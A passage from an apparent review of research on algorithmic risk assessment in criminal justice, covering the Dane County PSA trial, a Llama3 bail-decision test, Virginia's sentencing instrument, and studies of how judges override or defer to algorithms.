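Of the 943 cases without a printout, the judge and the PSA agreed in 659, so these cases cannot show which decides better. In another 195, the judge chose a signature bond where the PSA recommended cash bail. The data show how those people behaved, and each one who stayed out of trouble would have been a false positive for the PSA. In the remaining 89, the judge required cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows which was right.

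The researchers therefore calculated a range instead of a single number. One end assumes the unknown outcomes that most favour the judge, and the other assumes those that most favour the PSA. Even if all 89 of the judge's cash bail decisions were unnecessary, the PSA would have had more false positives if more than 89 of the 195 people were not rearrested, that is, unless more than 54% of them were. In the earlier data, 30% of the people to whom this judge gave a signature bond without a printout were rearrested. The published method also uses the cases with a printout, which narrows the range further.

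The PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge. It recommended cash bail in 36% of the 1,891 cases, while the judge required it in 25%. This extra severity did not clearly reduce false negatives, since the differences were generally not statistically significant. The gap in false positives was clear for men and non-white people. The PSA's total errors were also significantly higher among non-white people. For women and white people, the results on new crime were inconclusive.

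Ben-Michael and colleagues repeated the comparison with a wide range of relative weights for the two errors. For new crime, the results favour the judge if a false positive is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative, and are ambiguous below that ratio. The results did not favour the PSA at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

The paper's summary, that replacing the judge gives "worse classification performance", is somewhat stronger than this. If the two errors are equally bad, the trial does not show whether the judge or the algorithm makes fewer errors about new crime. The estimates that Chouldechova cites, which treat false negatives as the worse error, are well inside the ambiguous range. The 2024 version of the paper reports a clearer result for violent crime: the judge does better if a false positive is at least 0.35 times as bad as a false negative. That range includes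 the lower end of those estimates but not the upper end.

Someone who thinks needless jail is worse than a missed arrest should prefer this judge to the PSA. The trial gives someone with the opposite view no good reason to prefer either.

The researchers also looked for types of cases in which the judge should simply follow the PSA, and found them only among people with fairly high scores and a warning for violence. In those cases, following the PSA would have reduced errors by 0.4 percentage points on the most cautious estimate. The researchers describe all these results as an illustration of their method on partial data, not as the trial's final findings.

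### Why New York and Dane County point different ways

Kleinberg and colleagues found large possible gains from an algorithm and Ben-Michael and colleagues found none, partly because they tested different algorithms. The New York model learned from a very large number of local cases and could combine facts in complicated ways. The PSA uses a simple point system that is the same everywhere in the country.

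The PSA was also poor at ranking people by risk in Dane County. Griffin and colleagues found that people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. They name this as one likely reason the printout changed so little.

The results also depend on the cutoff for recommending cash bail. The New York simulation could hold the number of people in jail constant, so it tested whether the algorithm picked the right people. In Dane County, the algorithm alone would have required cash bail far more often than the judge did, and a harsher rule tends to produce more false positives even if it ranks people equally well. Local officials could have raised the cutoff without changing the score. The trial is therefore good evidence against delegating bail to this recommendation, but weaker evidence against delegating it to a risk score with a better cutoff.

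The other reason may be that the type of bail rarely changes how people behave. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, and that the other 95% would behave the same either way. If that is right, choosing between the two could not have prevented much crime in Dane County, even with perfect predictions.

It also exposes a weakness in how Ben-Michael and colleagues count errors, which they acknowledge. They treat cash bail as correct whenever the person would have reoffended on a signature bond. But if the person would have reoffended on cash bail as well, the "correct" decision would not have prevented the offence. Imai and colleagues had separated these people from those whose offences cash bail would prevent, but doing so requires stronger assumptions.

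### Language models as judges

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model, a system that is trained on text and answers written questions, as the only decision-maker. They used Meta's Llama3, which anyone can download. In the prompt, they told it to act as a judge in Dane County and to avoid unnecessary incarceration, but to require cash bail if the risks of missed court dates, new crime or new violent crime were too high. They gave it the 12 facts about the person used to calculate the PSA and asked for a 0 or a 1 with an explanation. They fixed the settings so that the same prompt always gave the same answer.

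Llama3 was harsher than the judge and would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail in every group by race and sex, with no clear reduction in false negatives. Its total errors were also higher in the 2024 version of the paper.

This was a hard test for the model. Llama3 did not receive the police officer's account or anything the lawyers said, which a language model can read and a point system cannot. The prompt did not include how many people reoffend in Dane County or how often its judges require cash bail, so the model had no local standard for what counted as "too high". Llama3 also dates from 2024, and later models are much more capable. The result is a reason not to hand bail decisions to a general-purpose model with a short list of facts, but it is little evidence of how a current model would do with the whole file.

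Other researchers have tested whether a language model applies the law as judges do. They gave a popular model the same cases that human judges had decided in an earlier experiment, under nearly identical conditions. The model followed the law more accurately than the judges did, and its decisions were more like those of students who had taken part than those of the judges. The researchers reworded the instructions to make the model decide more like a judge, but had little success.

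Accuracy in applying rules is different from the accuracy measured in Dane County. A model may apply a rule correctly and still be bad at predicting who will reoffend. Judges are also not always expected to apply rules strictly, particularly at sentencing, where the law often sets a range and leaves the choice within it to their judgment.

### From bail to sentencing

If at least a fifth of judges in New York City misjudged who would miss court, some sentencing judges probably make similar errors when they predict reoffending. A judge who imprisons people because they seem dangerous is making the same kind of forecast, usually over a longer period.

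Bail studies do not establish how much an algorithm could improve sentencing decisions. Judges at a first bail hearing know little about the person, whereas a sentencing judge may have heard a trial and read a probation officer's report. That gives the sentencing judge more useful information than an algorithm has, but also more irrelevant detail that could sway the decision, and bail studies cannot show which effect is larger. An algorithm may also have less room to improve predictions at sentencing, as in Virginia, where even a machine learning model barely beat the state's simple point system.

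Overly harsh decisions also do more harm at sentencing than before trial, because they can mean years in prison rather than weeks in jail. If a sentencing algorithm were harsher than judges, as the PSA was in Dane County, the case for keeping the judge would be stronger. But the PSA's harshness there came partly from a local table, and a sentencing tool could instead be more lenient than judges, as Virginia's is.

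Courts could run a similar trial at sentencing by randomly choosing the cases in which the judge sees a score. Results would take much longer, because people sent to prison cannot reoffend in the community until their release. Researchers would also have to extend the Dane County method, which handles only a choice between two options, to cover sentence lengths.

That kind of trial would still test only sentencing decisions that depend mainly on risk, such as whether a person convicted of a minor nonviolent crime can safely get probation instead of prison.

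## What happens when judges override the algorithm

Judges often override an algorithm's recommendation. The Dane County Commissioner did so in about a quarter of the cases with a printout of the recommendation, and judges elsewhere do so more often. An override may correct the algorithm's mistake or replace a correct recommendation with a wrong decision.

### When an override improves a decision

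If a judge has only two options, such as release and detention, overriding the algorithm corrects the decision when the algorithm was wrong and introduces an error when it was right. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a judge's overrides help overall only if the algorithm was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases.

Suppose an algorithm gets 700 of 1,000 cases right, and a judge overrides 200 of its recommendations. If she picks the 200 at random, she will replace about 140 correct recommendations and fix about 60 wrong ones, so the number of correct decisions falls to about 620. If she is good at spotting mistakes and fixes 120 wrong recommendations while replacing 80 correct ones, the number rises to 740.

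A judge can do better than chance and still lower the total. If 90 of her 200 overrides corrected real errors, she would be finding mistakes one and a half times as often as a random choice would, but the total would still fall to 680.

The threshold changes when one error is worse than the other. Let *k* again be how many times worse a false negative is than a false positive. A judge who releases someone against a recommendation to detain prevents a false positive if she is right and causes a false negative if she is wrong, so she needs to be right in more than *k*/(1 + *k*) of these cases. A judge who detains someone against a recommendation to release needs to be right in more than 1/(1 + *k*) of cases. If *k* is 2.6, the lowest estimate Chouldechova cites, the thresholds are 72% for lenient overrides and 28% for harsh ones. If needless detention is twice as bad as a missed crime, *k*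 is 0.5 and the thresholds are 33% and 67%.

Counting correct overrides can also make a lenient judge look skilful. Suppose a judge releases 100 people whom the algorithm would detain, each with a 30% risk of a new crime. She will be right about 70 times, even if she has no information that the algorithm lacks, because she has only used a higher cutoff. If one new crime is as bad as 2.6 needless detentions (*k* = 2.6), the 30 new crimes slightly outweigh the 70 needless detentions she avoided. To measure a judge's skill, researchers have to separate it from her leniency.

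### How Virginia's judges used the recommendations

The most detailed evidence on overrides at sentencing comes from Virginia. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free prison beds, the legislature also wanted to use risk assessment to keep 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. The instrument went into use statewide in July 2002. It covers people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison.

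A prosecutor or probation officer adds up the points on a worksheet. If the total is below the cutoff, they tick a box on the cover sheet that recommends an alternative punishment, known as diversion. This means probation or a similar sentence for someone facing jail, and probation or a shorter jail term for someone facing prison.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first tested whether the ticked box affected sentences. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just below a cutoff with those just above it. The groups are nearly identical except that only one receives the recommendation. People just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. In the appendix to the published article, they put the difference in sentence length at about 1.75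 months, compared with an average sentence of 10.7 months.

Judges paid attention to the recommendation to divert, but they followed it in only 44% of the cases where it appeared. They also diverted 16% of the people who scored above the cutoff. Prosecutors effectively made some of these decisions, because most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas and the plea agreement often fixes the sentence.

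In the second test, Stevenson and Doleac estimated the instrument's overall effect with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among eligible defendants with the change among ineligible ones over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that altered sentencing for both groups. The data covered about 64,600 people sentenced from mid-2000 to mid-2004.

Virginia introduced the instrument to reduce imprisonment, but the share of eligible people who went to jail or prison did not measurably change. Sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. Judges seem to have treated the lack of a recommendation for leniency as a reason for severity, although the instrument never recommended a harsher sentence for anyone.

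Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that crime fell, although locking up more high-risk people and fewer low-risk people should reduce it even if the total number in prison stays the same. In the published appendix, the share of people convicted of a new felony within three years rose by 0.8 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The 2019 version had reported a significant increase of about one percentage point. Some of the appendix's alternative tests still show small but significant increases, and none shows a significant fall.

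Virginia's separate instrument for sex offenders also had unintended effects. It could only raise the top of the recommended sentencing range, by 50%, 100% or 300%. Stevenson and Doleac's *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing* reports that sentences rose sharply for sexual assault but fell for rape. One possible reason for the fall is that a low score gives judges some protection from public blame for a lenient sentence.

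### Leniency to the young and harshness to Black defendants

Virginia's risk formula adds 13 points for being under 30 but only nine for five or more previous terms in jail or prison. Many judges would reverse that order because they consider young people less to blame for their crimes.

Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who had the same risk score, guideline-recommended sentence and judge. Based on their coefficients, defendants under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants did, and women received sentences about 12% shorter than men did. Unemployed defendants' sentences were about 7% shorter than employed defendants', although unemployment raises the risk score. Black defendants' sentences were about 12% longer than other defendants'.

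Judges could have had good predictive reasons for these differences if the formula misjudged some groups' risk. To check, Stevenson and Doleac also adjusted for the score from their random forest model, which included race. The gaps for age and race hardly changed. As far as the recorded facts show, judges' leniency toward young people and harshness toward Black people did not correct errors in the formula's risk scores.

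Judges who depart from the formula to be lenient to young defendants have an accepted justification in criminal law, and every American state has a separate justice system for children. Judges have no such justification for giving Black defendants longer sentences than others with the same score and recommended punishment, though the data may omit some legitimate differences between cases.

Despite the judges' leniency, the instrument raised the probability of jail or prison for defendants under 23 by about 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that it changed the statewide gap between Black and white defendants, but could not rule out a moderate increase.

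The 2019 version also reports separate results for the half of judges who reacted most strongly to the ticked box. Among these judges, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants'. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and these judges also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. This exploratory analysis used only part of the data, so it is weaker evidence than the statewide results.

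Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier researchers may have mistaken judges' leniency toward young defendants for prediction errors. Studies such as the New York simulation may therefore have exaggerated both judges' mistakes and the benefit of correcting them. The argument is strongest for sentencing, where the law allows judges to consider how much a defendant is to blame.

### What full compliance would have changed

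Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if Virginia's judges had always followed the instrument. Diversion can mean either probation or a shorter jail term, and the instrument recommends nothing for people above the cutoff, so the published appendix tests four rules for what counts as following it. The figures below give the percentage-point change in the share of people sent to jail or prison.

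| Rule | All eligible people | Under 23, relative to older people | Black people, relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jail or prison for anyone low risk | −19.3 | +12.1 | +3.4 |
| No jail for low-risk people facing jail; 12 months in jail for those facing prison | −7.3 | +7.6 | −0.2 |
| As in the second rule, but everyone else gets the average sentence for their score and guideline | +4.7 | +11.4 | −2.3 |
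| No jail or prison for anyone low risk; everyone else gets the average sentence | −7.3 | +15.8 | +1.2 |

All but the third of the four rules would have reduced imprisonment. The third would have increased it, probably because an average sentence is above zero even where some judges chose probation. All four would have shortened the average sentence. In the published article, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) count lower incarceration as a benefit of strict adherence and longer sentences for young people as a drawback.

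Young people do worse relative to older people under every rule, although this does not always mean that more of them would be imprisoned than before the instrument existed. Under the first rule, overall imprisonment falls so much that it would probably fall for young people too, though by less than for older people.

The effect on racial disparities depends on the rule. None of the four changes in imprisonment for Black defendants is clearly distinguishable from chance, but the first rule would have made their sentences significantly longer relative to other defendants' because it creates the largest difference between the punishments for low and high scores.

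Because of selective labels, these simulations cannot show whether full compliance would have reduced crime, and Stevenson and Doleac did not attempt an estimate.

### Measuring the skill of each judge

In Virginia, a judge may override the instrument because she disagrees about the risk or because she cares about something else, and it is hard to tell which. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reduces this problem by studying bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where judges may consider only the risk of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest).

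According to the NBER summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges detained people in 12% of cases where the algorithm recommended release and released people in 54% of cases where it recommended detention.

Angelova and colleagues separated skill from leniency by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 18% of those she releases commit misconduct. The researchers estimate what the misconduct rate would have been if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. If that estimate is 15%, her choices raised misconduct by three percentage points. Leniency can't explain the difference, because she and the algorithm release the same number of people.

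Selective labels complicate the estimate, because judges detained some of the people whom the algorithm would have released, and nobody can observe how those people would have behaved if released. As in the New York study, the researchers relied on cases being assigned to judges almost at random. For example, if misconduct among released people below a certain risk score is 12% for judges who release 80% of that group and 13% for judges who release 90%, the trend suggests about 14% for a judge who releases them all. The researchers repeated this calculation for many risk score cutoffs.

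The estimates depend on extending the trend correctly beyond the most lenient judges. Angelova and colleagues tried several ways of extending it, including one that gives a range for the missing outcomes instead of a single number, and got similar results.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and their decisions were also fairer.

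The judges may have had aims other than preventing misconduct, whatever the law required. If they favoured the young, for example, some of their leniency would look like error in the comparison. But Angelova and colleagues found similar results within groups defined by age, race, education and the severity of the charge, so leniency to one of these groups as a whole cannot explain the judges' poor results.

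There is strong evidence that most judges in one city made bail decisions less accurate when they overrode the algorithm. The Dane County commissioner may have been more like the 10% of judges who did better.

### Overrides that widen or narrow racial gaps

Overrides can widen a racial gap even when an algorithm recommends leniency for Black and white people alike. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) summarises research that found that, under Kentucky's bail reform, judges rejected the algorithm's lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, and the racial gap in release grew.

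Much of the increase may have come from differences between places. According to Stevenson and Doleac, the bail studies that found wider racial gaps attributed them largely to judges in some regions adopting the tools more than judges in others. If judges in mostly white counties follow lenient recommendations and judges in counties with many Black defendants ignore them, the statewide gap grows even if every judge treats Black and white people alike. In that case, training judges to avoid bias would do little to narrow the gap, and the state would need to find out why some courts had not adopted the reform.

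In child protection, staff overrides have narrowed a racial gap. Pruss describes a study of a Pennsylvania algorithm that helps call screeners decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. If the screeners had followed the algorithm, the gap between the shares of Black and white children they selected for investigation would have been larger. According to the study, screeners reduced the gap by considering each family's whole situation and allowing for the algorithm's limits.

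A smaller racial gap could mean that the screeners avoided needless investigations of Black families or that they missed children in danger, so it does not show that their decisions were more accurate. To tell which happened, researchers would need to know what became of the children in cases where the screeners and the algorithm disagreed.

### A sentencing tool that judges ignored

Some judges depart from an algorithm without considering its recommendation. In 2020 Pennsylvania told its criminal courts to start using the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which estimates the chance of a new conviction within three years of release from prison. The state wanted to identify people who could safely receive alternatives to prison. Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the instrument. Some did not know that their courts were supposed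 to use it.

The tool's design explains much of this. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission decided not to show judges the scores. Instead, the tool suggests that the judge order more information, usually a presentence report, about people with low or high scores. None of the judges Pruss interviewed wanted to change how they ordered reports. In some counties the reports contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant, and in others they already included a different risk score.

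Following the suggestion could also have harmed the people the tool was meant to help. A report can take 60 days, and a low-risk person facing a short sentence might spend that time in jail. One judge refused to keep a defendant in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

Many judges also worried about racial bias or thought an experienced judge would do better, but Pruss considers these secondary reasons. Even judges who liked risk assessment in general dismissed this tool, and over half wanted other information, such as which treatments work best in drug cases. The commission's early analysis also found that the tool had no effect. A study of override quality would reveal little here, because most of the judges had no recommendation in mind when they chose the sentence.

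### Overrides by parole officers

Parole officers decide how closely to supervise people who have already left prison, so everyone in the data is able to reoffend. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) covers people released on parole in Georgia from 2013 to 2015. Powell works for the state agency that supervises them.

An algorithm gave each person a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 5 meant standard supervision, 6 to 8 high supervision, and 9 or 10 specialised supervision. Officers could choose a stricter or looser level. The main analysis covers 8,352 people whose scores were next to a cutoff:

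| Officer's decision | People | New arrest within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the algorithm | 6,157 | 62% |
| Stricter supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
| Looser supervision | 941 | 63% |

Stricter overrides were associated with a new-arrest rate 5 to 8 percentage points lower, depending on the adjustments for differences between people. Looser overrides made no significant difference. Even in the analysis least favourable to the officers, the data are hard to reconcile with looser overrides raising the rate by more than about 4 points. Officers therefore seem to have saved some supervision time without much added crime.

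The result for stricter overrides is less certain because officers chose who received them. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers picked people who were more dangerous than their scores suggested, which would make the true benefit even larger. But the people whom officers supervised more strictly were also slightly older and had fewer past arrests for drug and property offences, which could mean a lower risk of any new arrest. The researchers adjusted for these differences but could not adjust for everything the officers knew. They also report that parolees were assigned to officers at random, but this does not solve the problem because the study compared people who did and did not receive overrides, not people assigned to different officers.

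Even if stricter overrides did reduce arrests, the officers were not necessarily better at predicting reoffending. Close supervision may help almost anyone stay out of trouble, in which case an officer could get the same result by picking people at random for extra supervision. *Risk Assessment Overrides*, a study of overrides by supervision officers, examined prediction itself and concluded that the overrides did not improve it.

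### What separates good overrides from bad ones

In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues found few observable differences between the better and worse judges. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for people with similar records. The two groups also had similar politics, backgrounds and years of experience, except that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

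The difference came from how judges used information the algorithm lacked. To test this, the researchers built a second algorithm that predicted judges' release decisions from the recorded facts alone, as if each judge applied her usual approach consistently. The better judges outperformed this second algorithm and the worse judges did worse than it, which means that the extra information helped the better judges but made the others' decisions less accurate.

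The researchers then surveyed the judges about what mattered when they set money bail. The better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the person could afford to pay, while the worse judges put more on demographic facts such as race. Court data showed that the worse judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk.

Worse judges also became less likely to release unrelated defendants, including low-risk ones, after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. In NBER's graph, their release rate falls by up to about 12 percentage points. The better judges did not react this way. The earlier case contained no information about the later defendants' risk.

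Some of the better judges' advantage may come from the release conditions they set rather than from prediction. They more often required drug treatment or counselling, while the worse judges more often required money. Treatment may have prevented misconduct, as closer supervision may have done in Georgia. If so, a court could get part of the benefit by offering treatment more widely, whoever decides on release.

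To improve overrides, courts need to know why judges make them, but many courts do not record the reasons. Virginia requires a written explanation when a sentence falls outside the guidelines. But when the risk instrument recommends diversion, this only adds diversion to the sentences that count as within the guidelines. A judge who imposes the ordinary prison term instead still complies and does not have to explain why. The state's records therefore cannot show why judges refused diversion in more than half of the cases where the instrument recommended it.

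Some of those refusals may have had nothing to do with the defendant. Stevenson and Doleac cite research suggesting that Virginia's judges divert low-risk people more often in counties that offer an alternative to jail, such as mental health treatment. A judge in a county without one might accept the algorithm's low-risk rating and still choose jail. In *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) observed officers who administer pretrial risk assessments and likewise traced their overrides to personal, professional and organisational pressures.

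Reoffending data are the right test only for overrides based on a prediction. If a judge releases someone because she thinks the score overstates the risk, later arrests across many such cases will show whether she is usually right. But if she shortens a 19-year-old's sentence because she thinks teenagers are less to blame, a later arrest does not prove her wrong. A court can still check whether she gives Black and white teenagers the same reduction.

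## What happens when judges follow the algorithm

A judge defers to an algorithm when they follow its recommendation but would have decided differently without it. Agreement alone doesn't show deference, because the judge might have reached the same decision anyway. In Dane County, the Commissioner agreed with the algorithm nearly as often without the printout as with it, so most of the agreement was not deference. To measure deference, researchers need to know what the judge would have decided alone.

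Deferring to an algorithm can be sensible if it has more information than the judge. Accepting its output without enough checking is automation bias. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes two kinds of mistake that result. For example, a judge makes an omission error by failing to notice that a score includes someone else's conviction, and a commission error by imposing the recommended prison term without considering a psychiatrist's report that contradicts it.

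### Three reasons to follow a recommendation

The simplest reason for a judge to follow an algorithm is that it gives her information. If she thinks a defendant has a 30% chance of reoffending and an accurate risk assessment puts the chance at 10%, she should lower her estimate.

Another reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, even an irrelevant one. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) asked legal professionals to throw rigged dice and then sentence a shoplifter. Those who rolled a low number chose about five months on average, and those who rolled a high number chose about eight.

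A recommendation can also protect a judge from blame. If she releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the public can see the mistake, but she can say she followed the recommendation. She doesn't need that protection when she detains someone needlessly, because that mistake stays hidden.

All three reasons raise the rate of agreement, so that rate cannot tell them apart. Other evidence can:

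| Reason | What changes in the judge's thinking | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Her estimate of the risk | She stops reacting to the recommendation when she already knows the score |
| Anchoring | Her estimate of the risk | She moves towards a number even when she knows it is arbitrary |
| Protection from blame | The personal cost of a visible mistake | She follows more often when public scrutiny increases, although the score is no more accurate |

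Judges' reasons for following the algorithm also call for different remedies. A more accurate instrument helps a judge who follows it for information. A judge prone to anchoring might do better if she wrote down her own estimate before seeing the score. Neither step would do much for a judge who follows the score because she is worried about press coverage.

### Kentucky's test of blame against information

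Kentucky's bail reform of June 2011 makes it unusually easy to separate the effect of information on judges from the effect of blame. Judges could already hear a defendant's risk label over the phone, and the reform added a recommendation to it. A judge who knew that a defendant was moderate risk learned nothing more about him from the recommendation.

Albright describes the judge's choice as a comparison of two expected costs. In simplified form, the judge requires money bail when

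P(misconduct) × cost of blame > P(detention) × cost of detention

P(misconduct) is the chance that the defendant misses court or is arrested again if released without money bail, and P(detention) is the chance that he cannot pay and stays in jail. Both cost terms measure harm to the judge's reputation.

Suppose half of the defendants who get money bail stay in jail, and the judge considers blame for a new crime five times as bad as a detention. She then requires money bail whenever the chance of misconduct exceeds 10%. If the recommendation halves the blame, the threshold rises to 20%. A defendant with a 15% risk now goes home without paying, although her estimate of his risk has not changed.

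If recommendations only inform judges, the reform should have had no effect. If they reduce blame, lenient decisions should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk ones. Albright tested this on about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The share of low- and moderate-risk cases decided without money bail rose by 15 percentage points relative to the trend among high-risk cases, an increase of about 50% from the starting level of 31%.

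A second comparison used only cases near the cutoff between moderate and high risk. After the reform, defendants just below the cutoff were 12.7 points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Some of that gap came from the label, and some from prior felony convictions, which were more common just above the cutoff. Before the reform, when neither group had a recommendation, the gap was 6.5 points. The remaining 6.2 points are Albright's first estimate of the recommendation's effect. Only 16% of defendants just above the cutoff avoided money bail, so the effect is an increase of roughly 40%.

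The law also required judges to hear the risk label, which had been optional, so some of the change could have come from judges who were hearing labels for the first time. To estimate how common this was, Albright used the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already used the labels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the effect is 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30 to 40%, in cases near the high-risk cutoff.

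Albright also examined people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk points. In this group, decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Judges hardly needed a label to see that these people were low risk, so information about risk is unlikely to explain the increase.

These results are strong evidence that a recommendation affects judges separately from the prediction behind it. The evidence that blame is the reason is weaker, because Albright had no measure of how much blame judges expected. Judges may have complied because the legislature had told them what it wanted, or because the recommendation gave them a starting point for a decision that took only a few minutes. In a more recent abstract, Albright attributes the effect to a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which could include things other than blame.

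Some anecdotes support the blame explanation. Albright cites reports that New York City judges, during a bail reform, often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail killed people. Part of the criticism was that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. Following a recommendation can therefore protect officials from blame they might face if they departed from it.

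Other accounts of Kentucky seem to contradict Albright. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates. Green and Chen cite an earlier study in which Kentucky's rate of release without money bail rose only to 35% and then declined. The accounts may differ partly because the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which would have removed some of the easiest cases from bail hearings and lowered the overall rate of lenient decisions. Albright excluded those offences from both periods. Jail numbers also depend on who can pay bail, so a change in bail decisions need not change detention by the same amount.

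### Judges facing re-election

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines bail judges who run in competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct changed little. A visible mistake is more damaging to a judge near an election, but the algorithm is no more accurate then.

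Angelova and colleagues used data on 38,953 bail hearings from November 2016 to July 2019. Seventeen of the 55 judges faced re-election in 2017. Over the whole period, judges usually overrode the algorithm's recommendations to detain, releasing 67% of the people it recommended detaining.

Fear of blame can explain more easily than information or anchoring why judges followed the algorithm more closely for a few months and then stopped. But a judge seeking votes might become stricter with anyone who looks dangerous, whatever the algorithm recommends. She would then appear to be following the algorithm when she was responding to the same criminal record it uses.

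Judges can also use a score as protection without deferring to it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, found that judges in pretrial hearings cited scores selectively to justify punitive decisions while facing heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. A judge who mentions high scores but not low ones may have decided before looking at them, so a reference to the score in her reasons is poor evidence that it changed the result.

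### Laboratory experiments from 2018 to 2021

Researchers first studied these effects mostly with people recruited online. In one experiment, participants rated the risk of 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. One group saw each defendant's COMPAS score lowered by three points and another saw it raised by three, within the limits of the scale. The average risk rating was 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second. On average, ratings moved by about 57% of the difference between the two scores shown.

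The researchers called this anchoring, but it could also be a reasonable use of information. The participants believed they were seeing real scores, and a person who trusts a score should move towards it. The dice experiment is better evidence of anchoring because everyone knew the dice had nothing to do with the crime. The COMPAS experiment does show that people often fail to notice a wrong score.

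In a related experiment with 225 participants, seeing correct COMPAS scores did not help people predict reoffending. Those who saw the scores were right 51% of the time, and those who did not were right 54% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. COMPAS alone was right in 65% of these cases.

Green and Chen's 2019 experiment tested whether people use the same advice differently for Black and white defendants. Each of 554 participants estimated the risk of 25 defendants awaiting trial, and a randomly chosen group also saw an algorithm's prediction. The researchers took the gap between the average estimate made without the prediction and the prediction itself, and measured influence as the share of that gap closed when people saw the prediction. If the average estimate was 40% without the prediction and 50% with it, and the algorithm predicted 60%, the influence was one half.

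When the algorithm's prediction was higher than participants' own estimates, its influence was 25.9% stronger for Black defendants. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to predict a higher risk than the algorithm did when the defendant was Black. Racial bias therefore affected both the advice they accepted and the advice they rejected. More confident participants tended to be less accurate.

Seeing a risk score can also change how much weight people give to risk when they make a decision. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this with 2,140 participants, about half of whom dealt with bail and half with government loans for home improvements. Some participants estimated risks and others made decisions, because asking the same people to estimate a risk before deciding would have drawn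 their attention to it. The researchers could then compare decisions made with and without the algorithm about people who seemed equally risky.

In the bail cases, seeing the score made participants react more strongly to differences in risk. For a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, it lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points. At a perceived risk of 60%, it raised the chance by 8.7 points. Detention fell overall, but by less for Black defendants, whose estimated risks were higher on average. In the researchers' simulation, this stronger reaction to risk widened the racial gap in detention from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

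The loan results were less favourable to the algorithm. Its score made participants' estimates of default risk more accurate and lowered the average estimate from 38.5% to 24.3%. The lower estimates should have led to more approvals, but participants still rejected about 22 to 23% of applications. The score had also made them more cautious. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had a 9% chance of rejection without the score and a 19% chance with it. Participants did not seem to realise that their priorities had changed.

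In sentencing, a score that draws a judge's attention to risk may lead her to give less weight to blame or to the harm of prison, even if she reads the score correctly. Green and Chen summarise an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. A risk assessment made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. But the experiment did not measure the judges' own estimates of risk, so it cannot show whether the assessment changed those estimates or the weight judges gave them.

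Participants in another experiment hardly reacted to a program's advice. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked people whether each of 50 Broward County defendants would reoffend. The participants answered, saw the prediction of a program that was right 68% of the time, and could then change their answer. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they did so in only 7% of cases, mostly to predict that the defendant would not reoffend.

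The figure is small partly because of the study's design. Nobody had a reason to change an answer that the program agreed with. A yes-or-no question also hides smaller changes, because someone who lowers her estimate of the risk from 45% to 30% answers no both times. In the COMPAS experiment, participants saw the score first and answered on a scale, so even a slight influence was visible.

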